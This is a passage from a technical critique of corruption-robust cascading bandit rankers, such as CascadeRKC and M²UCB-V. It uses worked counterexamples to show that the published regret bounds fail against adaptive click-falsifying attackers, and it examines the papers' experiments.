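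Suppose lists hold three items, the best three have click probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and hundreds of others have 0.28. Under the simple rule, the learner must detect a difference of 0.02 before it can drop any item. Until then, it rotates through all the items, and most lists have a click probability of about 0.63 instead of the best possible 0.79. Elimination by position needs only about 1/121 as many observations to remove the weak items from first place, and 1/36 as many to remove them from second. After that, only the third place can be wrong, so the learner loses at most 0.006 expected clicks per round.

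If C is known, their algorithm CascadeRKC combines this rule with the two-copy method of Lykouris and colleagues, using the slow copy with probability 1/C. Each copy learns only from the rounds in which the learner uses it. The fast copy has the usual confidence radius, √(ln(8mT/δ)/N), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The slow copy adds 2 ln(8mT/δ)/N to this radius to allow for a few false outcomes. When the slow copy bars an item from a position, the fast copy does too. If the fast copy has no items left for a position, the learner picks an item that the slow copy still allows there.

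CascadeRAC, the version for unknown C, has about as many layers as FORC has levels, and it chooses among them with the same probabilities as FORC. When a layer excludes an item from a position, all faster layers exclude it from that position too.

### When the attacker sees the list

Xie and colleagues prove that the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 false outcomes, or about eight for δ = 0.01. The proof assumes that the attacker's choice does not depend on the learner's choice of copy. But in their model the attacker sees the list before changing the click, and the list can reveal which copy the learner used.

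In the earlier example, two options have click probabilities of 0.7 (A) and 0.4 (B), the list has length one, C = 1,000 and there are 10 million rounds. The fast copy drops B after about 2,100 rounds. Every later appearance of B must come from the slow copy, so the attacker reports a click each time B appears and leaves all other feedback unchanged. Once the slow copy has observed each item about 1,610 times, its average is 1 for B and 0.7 for A, a large enough gap for it to drop A. The fast copy then also drops A, has no items left, and falls back on B.

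This happens after about 3.2 million rounds and takes about 970 false clicks, nearly all in the slow copy's data. The learner shows B for the rest of the run and loses about two million clicks. The required budget grows only with ln T, while the loss grows in proportion to T. The theorem's bound grows only with C and powers of ln T, so it cannot hold against the attacker in the paper's model.

When the attack budget C is known, a learner can widen the radius by C/N, as FAR does, instead of relying on random draws. No such remedy exists when the budget is unknown. Wang and colleagues show that if a bandit learner has regret R without an attack, an attack of about size R can make its regret proportional to T. This result applies to cascades because a cascade problem with lists of length one is an ordinary bandit. CascadeRAC's regret without an attack is a power of ln T, so its claimed bound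 fails too.

Requiring the attacker to commit in advance would not be enough to make these bounds hold, because Xie and colleagues count only changes to items on the list. Suppose the attacker decides before the run to flip every outcome of A. A's click probability then appears to be 0.3, and a learner with low regret soon stops showing it. Only the flips in the few rounds where A appears count toward C. The bounds need a definition of C that also counts planned changes to items the learner did not show. FORC's budget avoids this problem because a fake visitor uses up a round whatever the ranking is.

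### Block medians

Ghaffari and colleagues use the same definition of C. Their protocol also lets the adversary act after seeing the list, though their proof assumes one that commits in advance. For a known C, their algorithm first shows each item in 10C rounds. It then estimates each click probability as follows:

1. Split the item's recorded outcomes at random into blocks of b outcomes, where b is odd.
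2. Take the median of each block, which is 1 if most of its outcomes are clicks and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the medians.
4. Find the click probability that would produce this average.

Step 4 is the calibration. If the click probability is p, a block has a majority of clicks with probability

q_b(p) = Σ (b choose r) pʳ(1 − p)^(b−r), summed over r from (b + 1)/2 to b,

and the algorithm inverts this function numerically.

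The exploration bonus is A√(v ln t / N) + B ln t / N, where A and B are constants and v is the estimated variance, μ̂(1 − μ̂). It is smaller for items that users almost never or almost always click. The learner shows the K items with the highest totals.

When C is unknown, the full algorithm, M²UCB-V, runs copies prepared for C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and discards any that perform clearly worse than the best one.

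### Calibration at low click rates

With blocks of five and a click probability of 0.05, a block's median is 1 only 0.12% of the time. An item with 10,000 observations has 2,000 blocks, of which about 2.3 have a median of 1 on average. The estimate depends heavily on this small number:

| Blocks with a median of 1 | Estimated click probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.060 |

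There is a 10% chance that no block has a median of 1. The estimated variance is then also 0, which removes most of the exploration bonus. The estimator's typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary average, so it needs about 27 times as many observations to be as accurate. At a click probability of 0.5, it needs only 1.4 times as many.

The proof requires much larger blocks, with b above 15 times the logarithm of the number of observations. For 10,000 observations, that means about 139 outcomes per block. An item with a click probability of 0.05 would practically never produce a block with a majority of clicks, and neither would one with 0.3, so the learner could not tell them apart. (In the pseudocode, the same formula gives the number of blocks instead of their size, which makes the blocks about 72 outcomes long here and leads to the same problem.)

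In the analysis, this loss of accuracy appears only in the constants A and B, which contain 1/q_b′, the inverse of the slope of the calibration function. For a click probability of 0.05 and a block size of 139, 1/q_b′ is about 10⁴⁹. It also grows with the block size, roughly as the twelfth power of the number of observations, so it is not a constant. The claim that the estimator loses no accuracy when there is no corruption is therefore false for rarely clicked items.

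### Medians of clicks do not filter out false clicks

False clicks can change a block's median even when they are a minority of its outcomes. If two of five outcomes are false clicks, a single genuine click among the other three makes the median 1. For a click probability of 0.05, the probability of a median of 1 is then 14%, compared with 0.12% when all five outcomes are genuine. The defence uses medians on the assumption that false outcomes will be a minority in every block and so cannot decide the median. Its proof wrongly treats each median as if it came from genuine outcomes alone.

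The calibration then removes any benefit the medians might still have had, which makes the estimator an ordinary average with extra noise. Because the split is random, the distribution of the estimate depends only on the number of outcomes and how many of them are clicks, not on which clicks are false. Suppose an item has a click probability of 0.05 and false clicks replace 10% of its outcomes. Its recorded click rate is then 0.145. With blocks of five, about 2.4% of the medians are 1, and the calibration converts this back to 0.145.

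Any protection must therefore come from the initial plays. After 10C observations, C false outcomes can shift an average by at most 0.1. This limit protects the learner when the gaps between click probabilities are large, but not when they are small. Suppose two items have click probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, lists have length one, and C is 10,000. During the better item's 100,000 initial plays, the attacker erases 10,000 of its clicks, which lowers its average to 0.05. With a confidence radius like CUCB's, the item's optimistic value is still only about 0.066 after 10 million rounds, so the learner never shows it again. The learner loses about 490,000 clicks, while the corruption term in the theorem, mC, is 20,000.

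### The claimed bounds

Ghaffari and colleagues also adapt CBARBAR to ranked lists. In the notation used here, their two regret bounds are of order

- mC + m ln T / Δ for M²UCB-V;
- KC + K²m (ln T)² / Δ for the adapted version, CascadeCBARBAR.

The second algorithm, as printed, assumes that the learner observes every item on the list, which is not true in the cascade model. Putting each item at the top of the list assigned to it, where every user reads it, would fix this. The change works because CBARBAR estimates an item's mean only from that list, and the order of a list does not affect its reward. The modified algorithm, like CBARBAR, still needs an adversary who commits before the random draw.

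For lists of 10 items from 50, a gap of 0.1 for every outside item, a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the bounds compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Regret without corruption | Extra regret per corrupted round |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeRAC | 980,000 | 63 million |
| CascadeCBARBAR | 9.5 million | 10 |
| M²UCB-V | 6,900 | 50 |

By these formulas, CascadeCBARBAR would outperform M²UCB-V only if more than about 240,000 of the million rounds were corrupted. CascadeRAC's bound gives no useful guarantee once a single round is corrupted. But the true constants are far from 1. The procedure that selects among the copies of M²UCB-V multiplies the ln T term by about 440,000, and its bound also depends on the flawed argument about medians.

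### Tests with periodic and early corruption

Xie and colleagues tested their rankers on synthetic data and on data from MovieLens, Yelp and the search engine Yandex, with lists of 5 from 500 items. The attacker picked the least attractive item as its target and erased clicks on everything else. The periodic attack corrupted 10,000 rounds and then left 90,000 alone, over and over. The early attack, taken from Bogunovic and colleagues, put the same total number of corrupted rounds at the start, which came to 100,000 of a million rounds on synthetic data and 200,000 of two million on MovieLens. Regret, averaged over ten runs and rounded to the nearest hundred, was:

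| Learner | Synthetic, periodic | Synthetic, early | MovieLens, periodic | MovieLens, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC (knows C) | 2,500 | 68,900 | 4,200 | 24,300 |
| CascadeRAC | 4,900 | 72,500 | 51,200 | 66,300 |
| CascadeUCB1 | 23,300 | 134,500 | 208,500 | 114,800 |
| CascadeUCB-V | 27,300 | 89,600 | 403,200 | 314,900 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 29,400 | 97,800 | 79,600 | 186,500 |
| Ranked Bandits | 31,300 | 81,400 | 89,000 | 92,200 |

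Both robust rankers did best against the periodic attack, most of which comes after they have permanently dropped the bad items. Against the early attack on synthetic data, even CascadeRKC had only 15% less regret than Ranked Bandits, an older method for adversarial clicks.

The synthetic results do not test the theorems, because the learners cannot have used the confidence radii in the proofs. With those radii, the fast copy needs at least 350 observations of each of the 500 items before it can drop any of them. That takes about 50,000 rounds of nearly random lists, and each round loses about 0.2 clicks, so the regret would exceed 10,000. The reported regret for CascadeRKC under periodic corruption is about 2,500.

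This attack nominally has a target, but it suppresses every other item equally. Zuo and colleagues found that this approach fails even against ordinary cascade learners. Xie and colleagues also measured only regret, not how often the target appeared.

### Tests with inverted clicks

Ghaffari and colleagues ranked 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from LastFM. Lists had 10 items and runs lasted 40,000 rounds. The adversary inverted all observed outcomes in up to the first 25% of rounds. In what they call representative experiments, M²UCB-V reduced regret by the following amounts:

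| Compared with | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|
| CascadeRAC | 91.60% |
| CascadeUCB-V | 97.35% |
| CascadeCBARBAR | 98.41% |
| FTRL, a regularised-leader method by Ito | 99.60% |

CascadeRAC's regret was about 12 times that of M²UCB-V, and FTRL's was 250 times as high. M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens at every corruption level from 5% to 25%. On LastFM, CascadeRAC had slightly lower regret than M²UCB-V from 20% corruption upwards. Without corruption, M²UCB-V was among the best, and CascadeRAC was the worst.

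This corruption was untargeted, since it promoted no particular item, and it produced feedback that the cascade model does not allow. For example, inversion turns a user who rejects two items and clicks the third into one who clicks the first two, rejects the third and then stops. Every inverted list of 10 violates the model in some way, so a learner that checked for valid clicks could discard all the corrupted rounds.

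The runs were also too short for the algorithm as analysed. At 5% corruption, C is 2,000, and showing each of 500 items in 10C rounds would take 10 million rounds. Even a copy prepared for only eight corrupted rounds would spend the whole run on its initial plays. M²UCB-V may have done well because it updates its estimates every round and recovers quickly once the feedback is genuine again, whereas CascadeCBARBAR has to wait for the end of an epoch. The paper does not give the block size or the range of click probabilities, so it is unclear how much the medians contributed.

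Neither paper tested its rankers against the attacks by Zuo and colleagues or by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which are designed to put chosen items on the list. The simulation by Golrezaei and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because its fake users suppressed competitors and then clicked the products they wanted to promote.

### Random errors instead of an adversary

In *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations*, Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026) study false signals that occur at random. Each item has its own rates of false positives and false negatives. The learner checks the first item that gives a positive signal, finds out whether the signal was genuine, and earns a reward only if it was.

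When some positive signals are false, ranking items by how often they give positive signals can reduce the reward. Suppose item A gives a genuine signal 30% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, while item B gives a genuine signal 20% of the time and never a false one. A gives more signals, but putting it first earns 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 per round on average, while putting B first earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Putting A first earns less because a false signal from A ends the search before the learner reaches B.

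If all items have the same error rates, or if there are no false positives, ranking by observed signals still gives the best list. Otherwise, no score calculated for each item separately can always identify the best K items. Kaluguri and Karamchandani therefore search over whole lists with dynamic programming, which gives a regret of order mK ln T. They tested the algorithm on five language models whose answers to questions about news headlines were screened by small, error-prone judge models. Over a million rounds, regret grew in proportion to T for simple rankings and more slowly for their algorithm.

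The algorithm uses ordinary averages and confidence radii, so it has no added protection against an adversary who chooses which signals to falsify.
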